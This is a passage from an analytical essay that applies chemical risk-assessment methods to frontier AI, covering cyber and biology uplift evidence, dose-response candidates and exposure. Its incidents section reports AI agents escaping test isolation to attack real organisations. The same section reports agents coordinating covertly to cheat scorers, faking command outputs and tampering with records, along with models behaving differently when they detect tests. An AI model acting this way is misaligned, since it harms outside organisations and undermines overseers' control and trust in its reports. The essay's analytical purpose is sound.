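The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. It used these times to calculate the length of task each model could complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted.

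AISI also runs two cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an agent must carry out a long attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of ten attempts. It completed the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The networks had no active defenses and the agents began with a foothold, so AISI cautioned that the results do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

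Other developers are not far behind. In July AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. AISI also found that two recent models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for autonomy from the software tasks used by METR, an independent evaluator, which is close to AISI's own figure for cyber. AISI has also tested how models behave, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install.

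The evidence of hazard is less settled in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These abilities are useful both for making a pathogen and for ordinary research. Testers can let an agent attack a simulated network from beginning to end, but they cannot let anyone make a dangerous pathogen to test the model's advice. They have to test harmless substitutes or separate steps and infer the rest, much as toxicologists infer cancer hazards to humans from tumors in rats.

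### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and isolated the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI, on July 8 agents began exploiting a flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began containing it the next day.

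METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. The motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes were easy to spot and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

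OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first three incidents it found, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In all four, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude broke into real systems while looking for a hidden piece of data in a fictional exercise.

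- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs. Its reasoning identified the company as real, and it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that it was real.
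- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after its target became unavailable. It had tried to abandon the task several times.

These incidents are better evidence of capability than any simulation. Unlike AISI's May results, they show that agents can get into systems that real organizations operate and rely on. Anthropic found that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that the two affected organizations it could contact had not noticed. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown flaw.

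The evidence about conduct is more mixed. Testers had told the agents to attack something, though not these organizations, and the agents were still pursuing that task. Anthropic found that each Claude agent had worked alone, stuck to its assigned exercise and not tried to hide what it was doing. In the OpenAI incident, agents coordinated extensively and did some tampering with records. Agents in both cases acted outside the limits their operators intended, which is part of what people fear about loss of control. But neither case is an example of operators being unable to stop agents after noticing what they were doing.

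Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the models' behavior. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the test setup was more at fault than the model's behavior. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had acted recklessly. Even the internal model that stopped probably did so by chance, because when researchers reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

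A separate incident suggests that the misconfiguration does not fully explain the unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### Why the incidents do not provide a rate

Epidemiologists had to compare the Ohio workers' leukemia deaths with an expected number, because people also get leukemia without benzene. Investigators of the AI incidents don't need a comparison group, because they have transcripts of the agents' commands and can trace a break-in to a particular run. This makes the cause of a single incident easier to establish than the cause of most individual cancer cases.

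But an epidemiological study also gives a rate, which the incidents do not. Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems (about one in 23,500). It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs in all (about one in 69 million). When its researchers recreated the circumstances in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

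A regulator would want a rate for runs in which an agent has a similar task, no legitimate way to finish it and a working connection to the outside world. None of these figures provides that rate, because the 481 million transcripts include many from settings that had nothing to do with cyberattacks, while in the simulations an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how often those three conditions arise in ordinary use.

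The count of incidents is probably also too low. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The METR and Redwood investigation covered little outside July 7 to 13, although Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the research and the early disclosures, warns that accounts written by the companies involved are not independent forensic evidence. METR has since called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

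### Three sources of error in testing

Tests often understate what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports an observation by Apollo Research, a safety testing group, that models which fail without tools often succeed when testers give them better support. A model may also fail because it is allowed too few tokens, the units of text it processes. AISI limits its cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within that limit, and solved the sixth every time once the limit was removed. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would still improve with more.

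Scores can also be too high because agents cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that steals the answer has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, although it may have shown a more worrying skill.

A second problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The usual fear is that a dangerous model will behave well until it is released. Kaur explains that a larger test would not help much in that case. If the model adopts a single strategy once it detects the test, thousands of answers may all reflect that one choice, and the tester would learn little more from them than from a few.

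The Claude results point in the opposite direction. In Anthropic's simulations, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The tests might therefore overstate the danger, although Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated when it attacked real systems. When researchers edited that transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore cannot assume that recognizing a test always makes a model look safer, or that a model's account of its own beliefs explains what it does.

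The third difficulty is that the product keeps changing. AISI had already tested one version of Mythos Preview when a later version completed both of its ranges. Further training can matter even more. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. Safeguards can change as well. AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training by users.

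An AI test result, unlike a result for benzene, strictly applies only to one version of a model with particular tools and instructions and a given computing budget. Even those details do not fully describe the system in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents shared discoveries through a message board that was not part of the test. Testing one agent alone might have missed what hundreds could do together.

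### An identifiable product and known adverse events

Carpenter and Ezell anticipated much of this in 2024, when they asked whether the US could regulate frontier AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs. Under that system, which they call approval regulation, a company must test its product and the regulator can use the results to block it. This works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and knows most of what can go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, know how to detect it, and can usually observe it often enough in trials to estimate its probability.

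Carpenter and Ezell argued that frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions. Companies and users can modify a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when a changed model becomes a new product. AI may also cause harms that nobody has imagined. They compared AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They added that these problems might be solved, and that they were not claiming approval regulation for AI is impossible.

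The 2026 evidence supports Carpenter and Ezell's earlier suggestion that a regulator might need to approve some development activities as well as the finished product. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the models in the Claude incidents included another internal model and an early version of a third. A requirement for approval before sale would have applied too late to prevent these incidents, or not at all. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but an unreleased AI model can do damage while its developer is testing it.

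The point about unknown harms also held up, at least at first. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not anticipated the incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. It has now added such exercises, so this kind of adverse event is no longer unknown. Unauthorized access to someone else's computer system is also reasonably easy to define, perhaps easier than some drug side effects. It is harder to detect, since OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19 and two of the organizations Claude attacked had noticed nothing.

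Identifying a hazard requires less than approving a product. To approve a product, a regulator has to decide when a changed version counts as a new product. An agency identifying a hazard could instead describe an ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, and include any system that has it. The agency would still need to test new versions for the ability, but it would not have to show again that the ability is dangerous each time a developer updates a model.

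## What could serve as dose and response for AI

Dose-response assessment follows hazard identification. For benzene, the dose was measured in ppm-years and the response was death from leukemia. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of either, but researchers have measured how several of its effects change with quantities that might serve as a dose.

The table below checks five candidates against the conditions that made the benzene curve informative: a stable agent, a single scale for dose, harm frequent enough to count, independent risks, and an agent that does not react to testing or control. The responses in the table are ones that researchers have measured. If the response were deaths in a pandemic, every candidate would fail the frequency condition.

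| Candidate dose | Response measured | Conditions met | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Change in political opinions | Frequent, independent | Models with equal compute can have very different effects |
| Capability score | Novices' accuracy on biology tests | Frequent | A high score may not carry over to laboratory work, and models may detect tests |
| Task time horizon | Success at software and cyber tasks | Frequent | It leaves out hands-on work, and agents sometimes cheat |
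| Computation spent at use | Success at cyber tasks | Frequent; also a stable agent and a single scale, if the model and its tools stay fixed | Agents may cheat or share what they find |
| Hours of use or help received | Novices' success in a laboratory | Independent | Few people finish, and heavier use has not predicted success |

Dose normally means how much of something reaches a person. Training compute, test scores and time horizons describe how powerful a model is, regardless of who uses it or for how long. They are closer to what toxicologists call potency, which is how much harm a given dose of a chemical does. The computation spent when a model is used and the help a user receives are closer to dose in the ordinary sense, because they are amounts. An assessor would probably need both kinds of measure, just as a toxicologist needs to know which chemical workers breathed as well as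 how much.

### Training compute and persuasion

The closest thing to a published dose-response curve for AI comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked for about nine minutes on average with an AI model instructed to argue for a given position, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

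The 19 models differed in training compute by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in compute moved opinions by a further 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Returns diminish quickly, and doubling a model's compute adds only about half a point. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with 25,982 people, found the same general shape for short written messages from 24 models. The larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, so extra size has little left to improve once a model does both reliably.

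The 2025 experiments had a large sample and a response that the researchers could measure in every participant, but compute was a poor measure of the dose. Among models that companies had refined in their own ways after the main training run, each tenfold increase in compute added only 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same compute but different later training, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. They also trained a system to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With this system, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

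The researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation, and that number is more like a dose. Across different styles of argument, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, though the claims may not be the whole cause because the styles also differed in other ways. Still, the claims affected the same person who received them. The same would be true of a trial that assigned people different hours of chatbot use and then measured their loneliness. Hours would be a literal dose in that trial, much like years of work in a benzene plant.

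In cases of misuse, the dose is the AI's help to an attacker, and the response is harm to other people, who may never have used the system. Ten hours of advice might have no effect when given to one person but contribute to a disaster when given to another. A regulator therefore needs to know what the help enables an attacker to do, and then how that would affect other people.

### Test scores, task length and computation

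If test scores were a good measure of dose, people would get more done with higher-scoring models. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In a trial described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people with little biology training worked through eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

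That is a large uplift (how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a task). But the tasks came from benchmarks, including the virology test on which o3 did so well, so the trial is much weaker evidence about what novices could do in a laboratory.

AISI used a time horizon for cyber tasks, a measure based on how long tasks take skilled people. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The curve gives a probability of success for each task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%. If each doubling of task length halved the odds of success, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on four-hour tasks and 1 to 4 (20%) on 64-hour tasks.

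Toxicologists fit similar curves to find the dose of a poison that kills half the animals in a group. In METR's version, the task is the dose, the model is the animal and failure is the response. The curve measures how much difficulty a model can handle, not its effect on people. A regulator could still use the horizon as a measure of potency, because it reflects everything a developer did to the model, including the later training that a compute figure leaves out. But a horizon measured on software work doesn't show whether the model can teach someone to keep cells alive in a dish.

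Of the candidates for dose, the computation a model uses during a task behaves most like a chemical dose. A tester can keep the model and its tools fixed, let the model process more text, and measure whether it succeeds more often. AISI's results for GPT-5.5, with and without a token limit, give two rough points on a dose-response curve.

Each model needs its own dose-response curve, though, because a stronger model can do more with the same number of tokens. Adding up the computation of many agents is also a problem, because agents that share discoveries, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, may achieve more than the same number working alone.

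### Laboratory trials with novices

For biological misuse, the most useful response to measure is whether AI helps people do the physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers turned off (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone and without instruction in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research.

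In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit from those models and make a very large one unlikely.

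The trial had less power to detect an effect than its size suggests. Nine people completed the core tasks, the same number as died of leukemia in the first Ohio benzene study, but these nine were split almost equally between the two groups. Hong's team had planned for completion rates of about 19% in one group and 40% in the other. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

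Hong and colleagues also looked for a dose-response relationship within the AI group. Participants used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the eight weeks, but heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The researchers concluded that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship." The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck may have asked more questions. To measure a dose-response curve, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of help.

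Even then, the result would apply only to the models in the trial. Participants got access to a new OpenAI model on day 28 and a new Anthropic model on day 35. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models was a large part of the reason. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for one DNA task had asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

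That puts success at the hands-on part of the task as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implies. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models, although a new trial might still not show a large uplift, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

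*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists other trials with human participants. An early one, with 15 teams, found no significant uplift. Anthropic found none in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, and a wet-lab trial with eight people also found no evidence of uplift. Results from a wet-lab pilot with ten people tended to favor AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. Another controlled trial reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks, participants and comparison groups changed along with the models, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent rise in uplift over time comes from better AI.

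Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates a different problem. In a November 2026 trial, novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's new model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Judges scored the plans on a 14-item rubric, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The sample was small and included one outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial does not support such a broad conclusion, because two models that help equally would also produce no difference. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

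### From task success to deaths and damage

Even a perfect laboratory trial would count only people who complete a task, while the response a regulator wants to know about is deaths or damage. Researchers counted deaths directly for benzene, but for AI, specialists have to estimate the steps between completing a task and causing that harm, and they have done so in several ways.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) supposes a trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%, and can also help them write a satisfactory attack plan. Righetti asks how much this would raise the annual probability that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

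The calculation multiplies the number of people in each of three groups by the share who could make the virus, the share who could also overcome the other obstacles, and the share who would try in a given year. The table shows Righetti's central estimates and the expected number of capable attempts calculated from them. Where two figures appear, the first is without AI and the second is with it.

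| Group | People | Could make the virus | Could overcome other obstacles | Would try, per million per year | Capable attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 67% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.006, 0.012 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 26% | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.002, 0.034 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 26% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.001, 0.010 |

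Righetti assumes that about one attempt in five would start an epidemic. Multiplying the totals by 20% gives an annual probability of an epidemic of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 0.15% and 1.05%. With AI, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The hypothetical trial directly measures only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. That change alone would account for roughly a third of the total increase, raising the annual probability to about 0.5%. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help PhDs and the wider public, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. These assumptions are plausible, but a laboratory trial cannot test whether AI makes terrorism more attractive.

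The uncertainty is very large. Righetti's 90% range for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI, and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Their estimates also grew less certain with each step towards harm. The typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

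Other researchers have asked specialists for the final probability without a detailed model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza.

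The test score raised the estimate slightly more than the practical ability did, which is odd because enabling half of non-experts to make a virus is much closer to an actual attack. The difference may mean little, since both figures are uncertain medians, but it suggests that the experts had no firm view of how test scores translate into danger.

Most of the experts had expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' answers were right, the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%. Yet in a later survey with different participants and a similar question, the median was again 0.3%. Perhaps a high test score seemed less alarming once models had reached it, or perhaps the two groups disagreed.

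Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the probability that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause an outbreak in 2028 that leads to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They also asked how that probability would change if researchers repeated Hong's laboratory trial with newer models and got different results.

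| Share of the AI group completing the core laboratory tasks | Median probability of a major outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This is the closest thing to a dose-response curve for AI in which the response is a catastrophe. It is almost a straight line, with about 0.02 percentage points of risk for every percentage point of laboratory success. But each value on it is an opinion about an event that has not happened, and the middle half of the original estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

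Sixty-five participants responded again after learning the real trial result and seeing each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The real result was new evidence, so some convergence was reasonable. But people also tend to move towards a group's view when they see it, so the narrower range may not be more accurate.

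Righetti's estimates imply a much steeper line, with about 0.09 percentage points of risk for each percentage point of laboratory success. Some of the difference comes from the scenarios each source considers. Righetti counts smaller epidemics and assumes that AI helps with planning as well as laboratory work, which should make the line steeper. But Righetti covers only deliberate attacks by individuals and very small groups. An agency that used either line would have to explain why it rejected the other, and it would have little data to help it choose.

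The historical record is almost no help in estimating the risk of a biological attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is loose. If the annual probability of an epidemic were 1%, there would still be an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. If it were 0.15%, the chance would be 97%, only about 1.2 times as high.

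Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, have concentrated on cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), they asked specialists at a workshop how a model's performance on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, would affect the probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. The specialists made their own estimates, discussed their differences, and estimated again before the organizers combined the answers. An assessor can then use a later model's score to look up a distribution of probabilities. The paper describes the work as preliminary and covers only part of an attack.

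The look-up also involves choices that can change the answer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes an example in which a model solved 20 of Cybench's 42 exercises, but its developer had left five of the 42 out of the test. The assessors count those five as failures, which gives a score of 48%. They then assume that the model can solve the easiest 48% of exercises, judging difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each one, and use the experts' estimates for the hardest exercise in that range that the experts were asked about.

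The paper calls it "conservative" to count the missing exercises as failures. In toxicology, a conservative assumption usually errs towards overstating the danger, but this one lowers the model's score and therefore the estimated risk. The effect is probably small in this example, but the 1983 committee wanted agencies to state such default assumptions openly and apply them consistently.

Murray's team asks each expert for a best guess and a range, and carries those ranges through to the final estimate. This shows how uncertain the experts are, but not whether they are right. The team acknowledges that there is too little data on actual harm from AI to check such models properly.

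### Extrapolating to models that do not yet exist

Toxicologists usually extrapolate from high exposures to lower ones, whereas AI assessors have to extrapolate from existing models to stronger ones that nobody has released or perhaps even built.

The risk from a more capable AI model is harder to bound than the risk from a lower dose of a chemical. A worker who breathes a tenth as much benzene as the workers in the study presumably faces no more risk than they did, so the added risk lies between zero and the measured effect. When an assessor extrapolates to a more capable model, the measured effect is more like a lower bound, and there may be no useful upper bound short of the worst outcome anyone can imagine.

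Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve at answering questions and overestimated how much the answers would help novices. The experts in the first Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted that AI would match top virologists on a test years later than it did. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core laboratory tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median forecast was 40%, further off than the superforecasters' 16%.

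Extrapolating upward can also miss a sudden change in slope. Suppose a laboratory procedure has ten steps and a novice must complete all of them. If a weaker model raises the chance of success at each step from 70% to 80%, the chance of finishing rises from about 3% to 11%. If a stronger model then raises the chance at each step to 95%, the chance of finishing rises to 60%. A small trial of the weaker model could easily find no effect, and an assessor might mistake that for a threshold below which AI is harmless. The laboratory trial is at least compatible with this pattern, because people with AI got further through the steps but did not finish more often.

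Lowering several obstacles at once would have a similar effect. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising the share who would attempt an attack to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises them above 100,000. A curve based only on laboratory skill would therefore be wrong if people's willingness to attack changed at the same time.

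Tests create the opposite problem at the top of the scale, where a model that solves every exercise in a benchmark gets the same score as a much stronger model. SaferAI's most advanced case is a hypothetical model that solves everything in Cybench and in a second benchmark of real software flaws, so its estimates cannot distinguish between models beyond that point. The estimates also become much more uncertain as models approach this limit, because the experts know what current models can do but have to guess about more capable ones. Evaluators can write harder tests, but experts must then estimate the link to harm again.

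A capability's effect also depends on the defenders. A model that can find software flaws helps companies repair them and attackers exploit them. Damage may rise if attackers adopt the model first, and later fall below its original level once defenders catch up. SaferAI's risk models assume that defenses stay the same as AI improves, although its researchers expect small operators of critical infrastructure to adopt new AI more slowly than attackers. Assuming fixed defenses may therefore be fairly accurate for a small water utility but quite wrong for a large bank.

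Safeguards can have as large an effect as the capability itself. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate of 1.25% fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts also assumed that developers would keep the most capable models closed, so the lower figure would not apply if a developer released an equally capable model for anyone to download, even if its test score were the same.

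## Estimating exposure from deployment, access and attempts at misuse

For benzene, the third step, estimating exposure, mostly meant finding out how much workers had breathed in, because the people exposed to the chemical were also the people it could harm. With frontier AI, the people who use a system are often not the people it could harm. For example, someone could use a chatbot to help attack a hospital network and harm patients who have never used one.

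Some researchers already record the two groups separately. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) includes a questionnaire that asks a company to describe a model's expected users and the people its output may affect, "even if they never interact with the model themselves." In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged users and these affected outsiders to be the most vulnerable of seven groups. But the study defined exposure as how much people interact with AI systems or depend on them. A strict reading of that definition excludes someone whose only connection with AI is catching a virus that a terrorist made with its help.

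Nearly everyone is exposed to a pandemic, so the risk from misuse changes mainly with the number of capable people who try to cause one, rather than the number of potential victims. For loss of control, the equivalent factors are the number of agents running, their permissions and how long they run.

### Capable people who try

One explanation for why biological attacks are rare, described in *Dark Speculation* (2025), is that few people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one. AI could give the skills to people who already have the intent. Righetti estimates that AI help with laboratory work and planning would raise the number of people able to engineer an epidemic virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. Hardly any of them would try, and Righetti's central figures imply roughly one capable attempt every 18 years with that help, compared with less than one a century without it.

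The number of ordinary users has little effect on the danger of an epidemic. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). If another 100 million people started using it to write emails, the danger would stay about the same.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model's danger depends on who has it, because novices, experts, organizations and states start with different skills and resources. An assessor therefore needs a separate count for each group. Murray and colleagues estimate how many attempts each actor makes in a year, and set a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI.

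Exposure is also harder to separate from the hazard than it was for benzene. Benzene's toxicity had no effect on how many people worked at the Ohio plants, but a more capable model may attract more attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares nine cyberattack scenarios and finds that AI adds to risk through the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and that none of the four dominates. An assessor who varied only the chance of success would miss part of the increase. The number of attempts is probably harder to forecast than the chance of success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also predicts that AI will increase both, but with less confidence for attempts.

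### Users and running agents

Developers hold the best data on contact between people and models. Outsiders mostly see the totals that companies announce, which are not always comparable. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than a billion active users across all its products, while the 1.2 billion figure is for ChatGPT alone.

Figures for agents are more useful for estimating the risk of losing control. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its agent products ChatGPT Work and Codex had more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). But this is a count of people, and one person may run many agents at once. To estimate exposure from it, an assessor would need OpenAI's records of how many agents ran, for how long and with what access.

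Permissions may matter more than the number of agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that in December OpenAI opened its Dots agents to $20-a-month subscribers, after first limiting them to a $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. An agent that can spend money and write to strangers may pose quite different risks from one that can only read a calendar, even if both run for the same number of hours.

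Dots also divide their work among several models to save computing power. A user is therefore exposed to more than one model, and an assessor would need to know which model handled which task to match a capability evaluation to the exposure data.

Exposure to AI agents could be measured in agent-hours, much as chemical exposure is measured in ppm-years. One agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. Like ppm-years, agent-hours don't distinguish short, intense exposure from long, weak exposure, so 1,000 agents running for an hour count the same as one agent running for 1,000 hours. The risks could differ, because the 1,000 agents might share what they find, while the single agent might gradually collect passwords. An assessor would at least have to count agent-hours separately for each level of permission.

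Records from developers of closed models also cover a shrinking share of AI use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that total use of AI models grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the top four labs' closed models grew almost fortyfold, but their share fell from 64% to 23%. If those estimates are representative, a regulator with complete logs from all four companies would see less than a quarter of the traffic.

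### Open weights and internal use

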